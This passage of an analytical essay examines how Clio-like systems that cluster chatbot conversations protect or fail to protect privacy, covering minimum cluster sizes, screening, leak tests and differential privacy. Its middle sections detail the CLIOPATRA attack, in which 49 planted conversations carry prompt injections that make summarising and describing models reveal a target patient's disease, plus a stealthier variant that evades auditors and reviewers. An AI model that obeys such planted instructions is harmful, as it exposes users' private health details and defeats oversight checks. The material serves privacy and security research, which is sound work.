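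Other clustering algorithms can leave a conversation out of every cluster, so it isn't absorbed into a larger one, but its information is still lost. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology research, used one such algorithm, HDBSCAN, to group descriptions of failed attempts. The minimum cluster size of 60 was chosen for the analysis, not for privacy. The resulting 15 clusters held only 54% of the failed attempts.

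### What the describing model sees

A cluster's description could still reveal a small group that k-means has absorbed, but only if the group appears in the 50 summaries Clio samples at random. If 10 of the cluster's 1,000 conversations are dangerous, there is a 40% chance that the sample includes at least one of them and a 9% chance that it includes two or more. Even then, the cluster's name will probably omit them, because Clio is prompted for a name that reflects most of the summaries.

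Absorption can therefore hide more conversations than the minimum does. Suppose 100 conversations, twice the illustrative minimum, were dangerous out of the 1,000. The model would almost certainly read at least one of them, but on average only five of the 50 it read would be dangerous, which is far from most.

The same weakness exists in other systems. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes software that analyses the steps AI agents take. Its simplest method also uses k-means, and a language model names each cluster from a small sample of the steps in it. In *OmicsBench*, the naming model received the eight most central descriptions in each cluster and three from the boundary for contrast. Choosing central examples probably gives unusual members even less influence on the name than random sampling does.

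A single alarming summary may, however, influence a cluster's description more than its share of the sample would suggest. Anthropic warns researchers that Clio's names and descriptions tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations in a cluster. Anthropic also instructs the model not to hesitate to describe harmful topics, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. Anthropic does not report how often one summary has this effect, and an operator could hardly depend on it when there is a 60% chance that the model reads no dangerous summary.

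Clio's published accuracy figures don't rule out a small dangerous group hidden in a large cluster. Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,904 cluster assignments by hand and found that about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there. In a cluster of 1,000, that is 30 conversations, three times as many as the dangerous group in the example. The researchers also judged 99% of the cluster titles on ordinary conversations to be accurate, but a title can accurately describe 990 conversations and leave out the other 10.

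A numerical facet can reveal some of what the description omits. For its safety work, Anthropic had a model score each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. If the 10 dangerous conversations scored 5 and the other 990 scored 1, the cluster's average would be 1.04, which looks harmless. Counting the conversations that scored 5 would show the dangerous ones much more clearly. With the minimums on, however, the operator would have to withhold that count if the 10 conversations came from too few users.

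### What screening changes

An operator can also screen conversations before clustering them, so that fewer ordinary ones are mixed in with the dangerous ones. Clio's screener uses a language model to answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation and keeps those that get a yes. Tamkin and colleagues used it before the 2024 US elections to select conversations related to American politics, "even if only loosely".

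Suppose an operator screens 10 million conversations for a behaviour that appears in 1 in 100,000 of them. The classifier flags 80% of the real cases (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It finds 80 of the 100 real cases, but it also flags about 10,000 conversations that don't show the behaviour, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are real cases.

This classifier would look excellent on a more balanced test. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) estimates that about 8% of real queries to language models are malicious, and at that prevalence almost 99% of the classifier's flags would be correct. Overlooking this difference in prevalence is the base-rate fallacy. When the behaviour is rare enough, even a small error rate among the many harmless conversations produces more false flags than correct ones.

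For rare behaviours, the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an approximation for how far the flagged share differs from the true prevalence p, as a proportion of p:

f/p − (1 − r + f)

Here f is the false-positive rate and r is the recall. In the example, the first term is 100 and the second is about 0.2, so the flagged share is roughly 101 times the true prevalence. Perfect recall would add only 20 real cases to the 80, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,000 false positives.

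Real detectors can do much worse than the one in the example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors of attacks on AI agents. One of them ranks an attack above a harmless run about 88% of the time, but when 2% of runs are attacks, it produces 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. When 2% of runs are attacks, 11.7% of its alerts are correct if the harmless runs are plainly benign, and 3.9% if they are all difficult cases.

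Screening can therefore do two separate things, depending on whether the operator also enlarges the pool of conversations:

| Conversations analysed | Number left to cluster | Real cases among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000, unscreened | 250,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 250,000, screened | 252 | 2 | 1 in 126 |
| 10 million, unscreened | 10 million | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million, screened | 10,080 | 80 | 1 in 126 |

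Screening the same 250,000 conversations leaves only about two real cases, too few to meet a minimum of 50. But screening does reduce absorption. In an unscreened cluster of 1,000, each summary has a 5% chance of reaching the model that writes the description. The 252 conversations left after screening might form five clusters of about 50, small enough for the model to read every summary.

With the larger pool, 80 real cases would be enough to meet the minimum if they formed one cluster. Because the classifier misses a fifth of real cases, the operator must screen about 7.8 million conversations for a 95% chance of finding enough, compared with 6.2 million without screening. Screening helps because the real cases are no longer scattered among millions of other conversations, and an analyst has far fewer clusters to look through.

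Clustering also makes the false positives easier to handle, because many of them resemble one another. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged groups of conversations about résumés, computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. An analyst can dismiss each group by its name without reading thousands of conversations.

The false positives most like the real cases are harder to separate from them. Suppose the 80 real requests for help with a toxin fall into a cluster with 320 requests from toxicology students. About 10 of the 50 summaries the describing model reads would then be of real requests, and a name such as "Explain how toxins affect the body" would fit most of the 50. Screening has raised the share of real cases from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5, but absorption can still hide them. A second, stricter classifier could separate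 the two groups, though it would lose more of the real cases.

Screening also requires the operator to know what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio partly to find "unknown unknowns", and nobody can write a precise yes-or-no question about a risk they haven't anticipated. A broad question, like the one about politics, can catch more unexpected behaviour, but it also lets through many more ordinary conversations, which brings back the risk of absorption.

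## Experiments that test whether cluster descriptions leak

Minimum cluster sizes hide rare behaviour, which is justified on the grounds that they help keep private details out of cluster descriptions. Researchers have measured how often such details get through, both in ordinary runs and in runs that someone was trying to manipulate. No published experiment has varied only the minimum, so its effect on leaks has to be inferred indirectly.

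### Leaks in ordinary runs

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. They used Clio's auditor to grade the text at successive stages of the pipeline on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted text as containing private information if it scored 1 or 2, which meant that it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. They accepted a score of 3, which meant that the text narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand people.

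About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information by this standard. Once Clio had summarised each conversation, the figure was about 1.5%. Almost all of the final cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored 3 or below. (The paper's list of runs gives the sample as 25,000 conversations, which doesn't match the 5,000 in the text.)

These results do not show how much the minimums contributed. The minimums, the clustering and the instructions to the describing model all take effect between the second and third measurements, and any of them could have removed the remaining private information. To isolate the effect of the minimums, Tamkin and colleagues would have had to describe the small clusters as well and compare their scores with those of the large ones. The biggest improvement they measured, from 10% to 1.5%, came before the conversations were clustered,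 so the minimums could not have caused it.

Finding no bad descriptions is also limited evidence, because 5,000 conversations produce far fewer descriptions than summaries. If the run had produced 100 clusters, the rule of 3 would put the upper limit on the share of leaking descriptions at 3%, which is higher than the 1.5% measured for the summaries.

The test also depends on the auditor's judgement. Tamkin and colleagues found that the auditor classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, making about 25 errors. The examples included 607 real cluster descriptions that preserved privacy and 630 that people and models had edited to add made-up private information, such as names, addresses and financial details. The auditor is evidently good at spotting details that identify someone on their own, but the check did not show whether it can spot details that identify someone only to a reader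 who already knows something about them.

Annamalai and colleagues also measured how often patient details appeared in summaries. They had Claude Haiku 3, the model that originally wrote Clio's summaries, summarize 100 synthetic medical conversations using Clio's prompt. The patient's disease appeared in 49% of the summaries, their gender in 53%, symptoms in 27% and age in 22%. With a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the disease appeared in 73% and symptoms in 92%.

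This result is compatible with Clio's figure of 1.5%, because these conversations were all medical and mentioned all four kinds of detail, whereas Tamkin and colleagues used a sample of ordinary traffic. Clio's auditor would also pass most summaries that mention an age and a disease, since thousands of people could fit the description. A stranger learns nothing about anyone from such a summary, but a colleague who knows the patient's age and symptoms might recognise the patient.

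Some evidence suggests that a reader who sees only the output learns little. The researchers who built Urania tested whether an attacker who knew every other conversation in the data could tell, from the output of a system like Clio, whether it had analysed one particular conversation. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the attack mostly failed.

### When descriptions quote their sources

Leaks are easier to measure when the researcher knows exactly which strings are secret. For CanaryBench, released in January 2026, Mehta generated 3,000 single-message conversations on 24 topics and planted markers in them at a rate of 60%. The markers were fake email addresses, phone numbers and street addresses, along with short unique phrases. The software represented each conversation by how often it used distinctive words, sorted the conversations into 54 clusters with k-means, and described each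 cluster by quoting representative text from it. Mehta then counted the markers that appeared word for word in the descriptions.

Of the 54 clusters, 52 contained markers, and the descriptions of 50 of these (96%) leaked at least one. But the descriptions quoted so little that only 51 of the 1,835 markers (about 3%) leaked, so the risk to any one user was low.

Mehta then added a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and a filter that removed email addresses, phone numbers, ZIP codes and strings that looked like the planted markers. No markers leaked. The minimum withheld 22 of the 54 clusters, or 41%.

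The paper attributes the reduction in leaks to the two defences together. It has no run with only one of them and no leak rates by cluster size, though Mehta suggests testing each defence separately and trying minimums of 10, 25, 50 and 100. The published totals still allow a rough estimate of each defence's effect. All 32 clusters that met the minimum contained markers, and in the run without defences, all but two of the clusters containing markers leaked. If both runs produced the same clusters, at least 30 of the 32 large ones leaked without the defences, so with the minimum alone, at least 94% of the published descriptions would still have leaked. The filter therefore accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the leak rate, though it was set up with knowledge of what the markers looked like.

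The minimum also excluded only 136 of the 1,835 markers (7%) from the published clusters, because small clusters hold few conversations. Mehta argues that any identifier that gets through is at least mixed in with 24 other conversations, but an email address can still identify its owner.

CanaryBench tests a system that copies users' text into its cluster descriptions, and Mehta acknowledges that such a system should be expected to leak. That makes it an easier target than Clio, which instructs its models to paraphrase and to omit identifying details. The experiment is better evidence about minimum cluster sizes than about Clio, because it confirms that a large cluster does little to protect a detail quoted in its description.

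### An attack that needs the minimum

Annamalai and colleagues designed an attack, CLIOPATRA, to make a system like Clio leak. They ran it on a local copy built from Clio's published design and prompts, not on Anthropic's system. They published the attack in March 2026 and revised the paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

Each test added one synthetic medical conversation, the target, to 1,000 random conversations from WildChat. Claude wrote 100 targets, each a question about a patient drawn from a synthetic medical database of 47 diseases. In one, a user asks about an 18-year-old who has a fever and a stiff neck and once had bacterial meningitis. The attacker knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom, has the list of 47 diseases, and tries to identify which one is in the patient's medical history.

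The attacker plants 49 conversations, one fewer than the researchers' minimum of 50. These mention the details the attacker already knows about the target, so that their summaries resemble the target's and k-means puts them in the same cluster. They also contain prompt injections, passages written so that a model treats them as instructions instead of only analysing them. Some make the summarising model pass the planted content on unchanged, and others make the model that describes the cluster include any medical history it finds.

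An attacker can then use the minimum to confirm whether the target is in the data, because the planted cluster appears only if the target joins it. Without a minimum, the cluster would appear either way.

Because the cluster contains exactly 50 summaries, the describing model is also certain to read the target's. The other 49 come from the attacker and contain no medical history, so any disease in the description must come from the one genuine conversation.

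The published cluster shows only that somebody's conversation joined the planted ones. That person is very probably the target in a sample of 1,000, but in a sample of a million, another patient of the same age and gender could easily have the same symptom.

The attacker also has to know the minimum, which Anthropic does not publish. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that it is easy to infer, because Clio samples 50 summaries per cluster and the smallest cluster in a published screenshot has 51 conversations. Their inference is reasonable, but the screenshot shows WildChat data, and Anthropic may use a different minimum for its own users.

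### Extraction and guessing

The paper reports two measures of success. The first counts every disease the attacker names correctly, including guesses made when Clio's output is no help. The second counts only cases in which the attacker finds the planted cluster and reads a disease from its description; in all other cases, the attacker gives no answer.

Given the patient's age, gender, one symptom and the list of diseases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the right disease for 22% of the targets without seeing any of Clio's output. The table compares this baseline with the attack on copies of Clio that ran on four families of models. Each figure is out of 100 targets.

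| Models running Clio | Target joined the planted conversations | Correct, including guesses | Answered without guessing | Correct without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89 | 81 | 65 | 64 |
| Gemma | 46 | 44 | 19 | 19 |
| LLaMA | 52 | 42 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude | 43 | 39 | 17 | 17 |

The result for Claude, 39% against a baseline of 22%, combines extraction with lucky guesses. In that version of the attack, a language model reads all of the cluster descriptions and then names a disease. A simpler version searches the descriptions for the known details and falls back on the baseline guess if it finds nothing. It was right for 34 targets, 17 by extraction and 17 by guessing. Guessing would have been right for about four of the 17 extractions, so Clio's output revealed about 13 diseases per 100 targets that the attacker would not have guessed.

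The combined measure also depends on how good the guesser is. When Annamalai and colleagues gave the guesser an example of each disease, its success rate rose from 22% to 36%, close to the original attack's 39%. The simpler attack also improved, from 34% to 44%, but its lead over the guesser shrank from 12 percentage points to 8.

Extraction without guessing is less common but more serious, because the answers were almost always correct. An attacker whose guesses are right 22% of the time doesn't know which ones to believe. The only error in extraction was with Qwen, whose summary named a different disease from the one in the conversation. In a later test where the attacker knew five symptoms, all 163 extractions across the four families were correct. By the rule of 3, the error rate under those conditions is probably below 2%.

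Claude's better results seem to come mainly from the summarising step. Claude Haiku 3 left out symptoms much more often than the Qwen model, so there was less for the planted conversations to match. Clio's prompts were also written for Claude. Even when the target joined the planted conversations in a cluster, its summary often omitted the disease, or the cluster description used another name for it, such as "kidney infection" for pyelonephritis.

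The synthetic targets made the attack easier in one respect, because the prompt that generated them required each conversation to include the patient's age, gender, race, symptoms and medical history. Real users who ask about their health often mention only some of these, though the researchers found messages similar to the synthetic ones in WildChat. They also argue that a privacy system has to protect unusual users as well as typical ones, so it is standard to test with unusually exposed targets.

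A second experiment used a secret that an attacker could not guess. The researchers wrote 100 requests to build an app, each with a company's name and a random 24-character key of the kind that software uses to log in to a service. An attacker who knew the company and the type of app recovered the key in 56% of cases with the Claude models. In the other 44%, the key was missing from the conversation's summary. However, the requests asked for the name and key to appear exactly as written, which may have encouraged the summarising model to copy them. Clio's instructions clearly cover both company names and keys, so the objection that ages and diseases were never supposed to be secret does not apply to this result.

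### How the attack weakens in larger samples

Anthropic runs Clio on far more than 1,000 conversations. Annamalai and colleagues tested larger samples with an attacker who knew five of the patient's symptoms, and who gave no answer when the attack failed. With the Claude models, the results were:

| Conversations analysed | No answer | Disease extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 8% |
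| 100,000 | 98% | 2% |

The researchers kept the average cluster at 50 conversations, so a sample of 100,000 had about 2,000 clusters. With that many clusters, k-means is more likely to put the target in a different medical cluster from the planted conversations. At this sample size, it grouped only 5 of the 100 targets with the 49 planted conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues consider even 2% a serious failure, because those patients lose their privacy completely and the attacker knows it. Privacy researchers usually hold that a good average does not excuse exposing a few people. But the 2% comes from only two cases in 100, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Two cases are also too few to support a claim of perfect precision at that size.

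Anthropic's actual samples are larger than those in the experiment, often 250,000 conversations or more. In the experiment, each tenfold increase in sample size reduced extractions to between a quarter and a third of their previous level. If that trend continued, about one target in 200 would be exposed in a sample of a million, but nobody has tested this.

The experiment also left out random sampling from a larger body of traffic. If the 100,000 conversations were a 1% sample, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 2% to at most 1 in 5,000, because the target would usually be missing. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the attacker can plant more conversations and answer only when the attack works. That preserves the attacker's confidence in each answer, but the attack still fails when the target isn't in the sample.

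Planting more conversations also makes the describing model less likely to read the target's summary. With 1,000 planted conversations in a sample of 100,000, 9 of the 100 targets joined the planted cluster when Clio ran on Claude. The describing model reads only 50 of the cluster's 1,001 summaries, so it has a 5% chance of reading the target's. The chance that a target joins the cluster and has its summary read is therefore less than 0.5%.

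Small runs are a more realistic worry. Annamalai and colleagues conclude that running a system like Clio on 1,000 or 10,000 conversations is inherently unsafe. Operators may do this unintentionally, because screening can reduce millions of conversations to a few thousand before clustering. An attacker who could guess the screening question might plant conversations that pass it, and the target's conversation would then have far fewer clusters to fall into. The researchers did not test screened data, so it is unclear how much this matters.

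### The layers that the experiment tested, and those it left out

Annamalai and colleagues describe Clio as removing clusters with too few conversations or users, but the pseudocode for their copy of Clio checks only the number of conversations. All 49 planted conversations could have come from one account. In that case, the cluster would have included only two accounts, counting the target's, and a minimum of five accounts would have blocked it.

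An attacker could get around this by opening more accounts. Annamalai and colleagues consider this realistic because Clio had found networks of automated accounts working together. But Anthropic banned one such network after finding through Clio that it was producing spam for search engines, so dozens of similar medical questions from new accounts might also attract attention. The experiment provides no evidence about how many accounts an attacker could open or how long they would last.

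By contrast, the researchers tested the auditor thoroughly, running it on the 163 clusters from which they had extracted a disease with five known symptoms. It failed to flag any of them as a privacy violation, whether they used a model from the same family as the rest of the pipeline or Claude Sonnet 4.5. More than half (57.7%) received the top score of 5.

This is compatible with the auditor's score of 98% on Clio's own test, where the private information was details like names and addresses. In its explanations for the high scores, the auditor correctly stated that the descriptions contained no names or places, that the ages and genders were common, and that the diseases were generic. Clio's instructions to the auditor give a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts as an example of a 5, because nothing in it identifies the user. The auditor sees only the text it is given, so it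 cannot detect that 49 of the 50 conversations came from someone who already knew the patient's symptoms. A more capable model would have the same difficulty unless the operator also gave it information about the accounts behind the cluster.

Human reviewers might notice a description that is oddly specific about one patient. Annamalai and colleagues therefore wrote a stealthier version of the attack, which makes the description look like an ordinary request for help with an academic paper about the disease. They also varied the wording so that software looking for duplicates would not find identical conversations. Among clusters that the target had joined, the share of descriptions that mentioned an age, gender or symptom fell from 100% to 15% or less. Extractions fell only from 26 to 25 in 100 with Claude, but from 37 to 13 with Gemma. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers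 would miss these descriptions.

### The dispute over whether planting is practical

Anthropic responded to the general idea of planted conversations in its August 2026 threat model, which sets out the privacy risks of sharing clusters with outside researchers. It considers such an attack possible, but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". It argues that an attacker doesn't know in advance when Anthropic will sample conversations or what question a study will ask. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, cluster tightly enough to meet the minimums, and pass both automated and human review. An attacker who succeeded would influence only a few abstract cluster labels.

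Sampling makes it very unlikely that an attacker could expose one particular person. The planted conversations in the experiment were also written for specific models and for one facet, the user's overall request. A study of whether the assistant disagreed with the user would probably produce quite different summaries. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully test whether the attack carries over from one model to another.

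The experiment also makes other obstacles look weaker. Automated review caught none of the 163 leaks. The conversation minimum hinders someone who wants a cluster to appear regardless, but the attack uses it as a signal. Anthropic describes an attacker who tries to push the target into a revealingly small cluster, but does not discuss planted text that instructs the describing model to reveal something. Such instructions let the attack recover a named disease, which is more valuable to an attacker than an abstract label. And although the question for a given study is hard to predict, many researchers will ask what task the user wanted help with.

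Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers now receive the clusters and that people already automate their use of Claude on a large scale. An attacker has to see the output, and when only Anthropic's staff could see it, an outside attacker needed a curious employee to read it. Anthropic has since published the clusters from its 2026 studies, so anyone can look for a planted one. Large-scale automation makes it more plausible that someone could produce enough conversations, but it doesn't show that they would get past Anthropic's sampling, account minimum and reviewers.

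Outside opinion has fallen between the two positions. In *Research highlight*, a blog post from March 2026, Ted called the attack "a new and clever take on an old attack", since privacy researchers have known for decades that someone who can add records can defeat k-anonymity. Ted, who runs a privacy consultancy and favours differential privacy, criticised the original Clio paper for overlooking planted data entirely. Ted also noted that the attack had worked only in the laboratory, and that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic sampled conversations and apparently did not share the results publicly. The sampling argument still holds, but the argument from restricted access no longer applies to the studies Anthropic published in August 2026.

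Anthropic separately considers people who plant conversations to make a topic look more common than it is or to make a cluster appear. It classifies this as a threat to research accuracy, not privacy, and dismisses it as impractical for the same reasons. But this attacker has an easier task, because no particular target has to be in the sample. The attacker only needs some of the planted conversations to be sampled and to meet the minimums.

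Annamalai and colleagues also outline how someone might attack the systems that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google use to study conversations, but they have not tried it. OpenAI's system assigns conversations to fixed categories, so there is no written description to manipulate. An attacker could still use planted accounts to push a small category over its minimum number of users, then subtract those accounts from the published count.

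Annamalai and colleagues have shown that, in small samples, a minimum cluster size of 50, Clio's prompts and its auditor do not reliably stop attacks that use planted conversations. They haven't shown that the attack works on Anthropic's production system. Anthropic has given plausible reasons why it would be hard there, but hasn't published measurements of how hard. The outside audit of its 2026 release doesn't show this either, because the auditors worked only from the published clusters. Anthropic could test the attack by planting conversations around synthetic targets, with its normal sampling, account minimum and human review in place.

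## Minimums applied to noisy counts

With an exact minimum, a single conversation can determine whether a cluster qualifies. CLIOPATRA exploits this by planting just too few conversations to reach the minimum. A higher minimum has the same weakness. Adding random noise to the count before comparing it with the minimum makes the outcome less predictable, by an amount the operator can calculate.

### What differential privacy requires

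Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as one conversation. A program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

One conversation can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Ignoring δ, if a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's conversation is in the data, the results can raise that to at most 52% when ε is 0.1 and 73% when ε is 1.

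The condition covers every pair of datasets, including pairs in which an attacker wrote 49 of the conversations, so it holds regardless of what the attacker planted or already knew.

An exact minimum of 50 fails this test because adding one conversation to a cluster of 49 raises its probability of appearing from 0 to 1. Passing would require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which is impossible unless δ is 1, and any method would pass with a δ of 1.

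Differential privacy does not prevent every unwelcome inference. The cluster of nursing students who failed a drug test would probably appear with or without any one student's conversation, so a classmate could still draw the same conclusion about that student.

### Deriving the minimum from a privacy level

The usual fix is to add noise to the count from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is 1/ε, so the noise is within 3 of zero 95% of the time at ε = 1, and within 30 at ε = 0.1. An extra conversation raises the true count by one, which changes the probability of any noisy count by a factor of at most e^ε.

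That is enough for a cluster that would exist anyway. The harder case is one that exists only because of a single person, such as a search query that nobody else has typed. Without that person, the query cannot appear in the results at all. With them, its count is 1, and its chance of reaching the minimum T must be no more than δ:

P(1 + noise ≥ T) = ½ e^(−ε(T − 1)) ≤ δ

The smallest T that satisfies this is

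T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

This assumes that each person contributes once, to one cluster. If δ is 0.00001, the logarithm is about 10.8, which gives these minimums:

| ε | Largest change in a probability | Minimum | Smallest cluster with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.11 | 109 | 133 |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 12 | 15 |
| 5 | × 148 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 25 | × 72 billion | 1.4 | 2 |

The minimum now follows from a stated level of privacy, unlike the minimum of ten that statistical offices adopted largely by custom. But someone still has to choose ε and δ, and Annamalai and colleagues list the difficulty of choosing them as one obstacle to using differential privacy in practice.

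At ε = 1, the noisy minimum is well below the exact minimum of 50 in the earlier examples, so adding noise need not mean withholding more small clusters than operators may already withhold. Noise also helps against differencing. In the epilepsy example, the two tables had 64 and 63 accounts. With separate noise on each count at ε = 1, the difference between the published counts has a standard deviation of 2, which obscures the one subscriber. However, the privacy losses add up, so the two tables together satisfy only ε = 2.

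According to *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026), some of the earliest work of this kind was by Korolova and colleagues, who in 2009 added Laplace noise to each search query's count and released the queries whose noisy counts were above a threshold. Researchers now call the problem partition selection. Some later systems use Gaussian noise instead. For these, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum as 1 + σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ), where σ is the noise's standard deviation and Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is about 4.3 when δ is 0.00001.

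In 2021, researchers proved which rule gives each item the highest possible chance of release when each person contributes only one item. Under the definition of differential privacy, an item with a count of 1 can appear with probability at most δ, an item with a count of 2 with probability at most e^ε · δ + δ, and so on. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this limit is below 0.1% for a count of 5, 35% for 11 and 76% for 12, so the Laplace rule's minimum of 12 is close to the best possible. The gap is larger at ε = 0.1, where the best rule releases an item about half the time at a count of 86 and the Laplace rule does so at 109.

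People usually contribute more than one item and must divide a limited contribution among them. *DP-SIPS* (2023) describes a method that runs the selection several times, each time removing the items it has already found. Each person's contribution then goes to their remaining items, which gives rarer ones a better chance of being selected.

### Urania

Urania, a system from Google Research, applies differential privacy to the whole process of clustering and describing conversations. *Urania* sets out four steps:

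1. The software summarises and embeds the conversations much as Clio does, but finds the cluster centres with a private version of k-means, in which noise prevents any one conversation from moving a centre much.
2. The software adds noise to each cluster's size and skips the cluster if the result is below a minimum.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. The software counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
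4. Another model writes the cluster's name and description from the top keywords alone.

The model in the last step never reads a conversation or its summary, so a planted instruction cannot reach it. At most, the instruction could change which keywords the earlier model picks. Nothing the last model does with the keywords can weaken the guarantee, because differential privacy still holds after any further processing that does not use the original data again.

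Urania's privacy proof holds for any value of the noisy minimum, because the centres, sizes and keyword counts already contain enough noise. But a minimum is essential when the operator builds the keyword list from private conversations, since a word that only one person used could identify them. If each conversation can supply five candidate keywords, the privacy allowance has to cover all five, and by Urania's formula a keyword's noisy count must exceed 55 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

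The researchers tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared it with a simplified copy of Clio. They measured topic coverage, the share of topics in the copy's summaries that Urania's summaries also captured. The total ε in this table adds 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list to the two values the researchers varied:

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topic coverage |
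|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Describing clusters by keywords reduces coverage only slightly on its own, since the version without noise still reached 91%. Most of the loss comes from the noise. The strictest setting lost nearly all coverage, even though its total ε was still 5. A larger sample should help, because the noise does not grow with the number of conversations, but the experiment did not measure how much.

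Urania's private summaries look better on other measures. Language models that compared individual summaries preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. But when a model graded the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The examples also suggest that the models preferred broader summaries. For a user who asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio gave the cluster name "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania gave "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

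Researchers at Google have since used Urania to study prompts for generating and editing images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) states that its summaries will not contain sensitive data even if the keywords do. Differential privacy does not guarantee this, because it only limits the influence of each conversation. A private individual's name that hundreds of users typed could still pass into the keyword list and then into a summary.

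### What noise does to rare topics

The researchers attribute much of Urania's lost coverage to the private clustering. As they reduced ε, the algorithm found fewer usable centres, and some were so badly placed that no conversations were assigned to them. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%, so the researchers suspect that the algorithm systematically excludes some kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. Small groups are the most likely to be excluded, because noise that hides one conversation's effect on a centre also obscures the effect of a dozen.

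A small cluster that gets its own centre and passes the minimum may still receive the wrong description. At the strictest setting, the noise on each keyword count has a scale of 5. Among 200 keywords that nobody in the cluster used, about one will have a noisy count of 23 or more. In a cluster of 15 conversations, an irrelevant keyword can therefore easily outrank one that all 15 share.

Noise can also push an empty cluster over the minimum. Urania then gives the cluster random keywords, so the model describes a topic that nobody discussed. Leaving such clusters out would reveal that they were empty. At ε = 1 for cluster sizes, a minimum of 12 would let through about one empty cluster in 220,000, but a minimum of 3 would let through one in 27. With the lower minimum, an analyst looking for rare dangers could find descriptions of dangers that appear in none of the conversations.

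Dividing the privacy allowance among more questions raises the minimum for each. SHIP sorts conversations into categories and subcategories for several attributes at once, such as symptoms and diagnostic tests. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 were enough for one selection, the minimum would be about 10. Splitting the same allowance among four attributes with three levels each would raise it to about 34. Chen and colleagues partly make up for this by having a language model suggest missing categories from its general knowledge.

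A category fixed in advance, rather than drawn from the data, needs no minimum, because its name reveals nothing about anyone. The operator can publish a noisy count for it, however small. Suppose a classifier correctly finds 12 conversations about making a nerve agent. A minimum of 50 applied to the exact count would hide them, but a noisy count at ε = 1 would be between 9 and 15 about 95% of the time. As with screening, this works only for dangers the operator has thought of.

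### Themes fixed in advance

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* introduces DP-SPIN, a system that uses a fixed set of themes drawn from separate data. It divides each record's weight of at most 1 among up to three themes, adds up the weights for each theme, and adds noise to the totals. In the main experiments, it then released the ten largest themes, and a language model wrote a summary from them.

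This cutoff is a rank, so a theme of any size has to exceed the tenth-largest one after noise is added. In the paper, Behrooz Razeghi tested this by adding an artificial theme to the list and inserting varying numbers of records about it. The system seldom released the theme when there were few such records, and generally released it more often as the number grew. Even then, the language model sometimes left it out of the summary. Because the theme was already on the list, the test doesn't show whether the system can discover an unexpected one.

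The data were consumer complaints, beauty-product reviews and restaurant reviews, not conversations with an assistant. For comparison, Razeghi built a system modelled on Urania, with 10 clusters, a noisy minimum of 50 and a publicly known total of 2,000 protected records. At an overall ε of 1, the system used 0.15 of this for cluster sizes. With this noise, a cluster of 40 records has a 12% chance of passing the minimum, and a cluster of 60 has a 10% chance of failing it. But the average cluster held 200 records, so absorption into larger clusters probably hid more rare topics than the minimum did.

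A language model graded the summaries from 1 to 5. On the three datasets, DP-SPIN averaged 4.7 to 5 for both coverage and faithfulness. The Urania-style system averaged 4.0 to 4.3 for coverage and 3.7 to 4.0 for faithfulness, but did as well or better on insight. Each average is based on only three summaries. The model judged each summary only against the noisy data behind it, so the scores cannot show which topics the noise removed. A list of common keywords with noisy counts scored 5 for both coverage and faithfulness on all three datasets.

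### The attack on Urania

Annamalai and colleagues tried CLIOPATRA on a simplified version of Urania, using the possible ages, genders and diseases as the keyword list. This table shows the attack's precision, the percentage of the attacker's answers that were correct:

| Models | Urania at ε = 25 | Urania at ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
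| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

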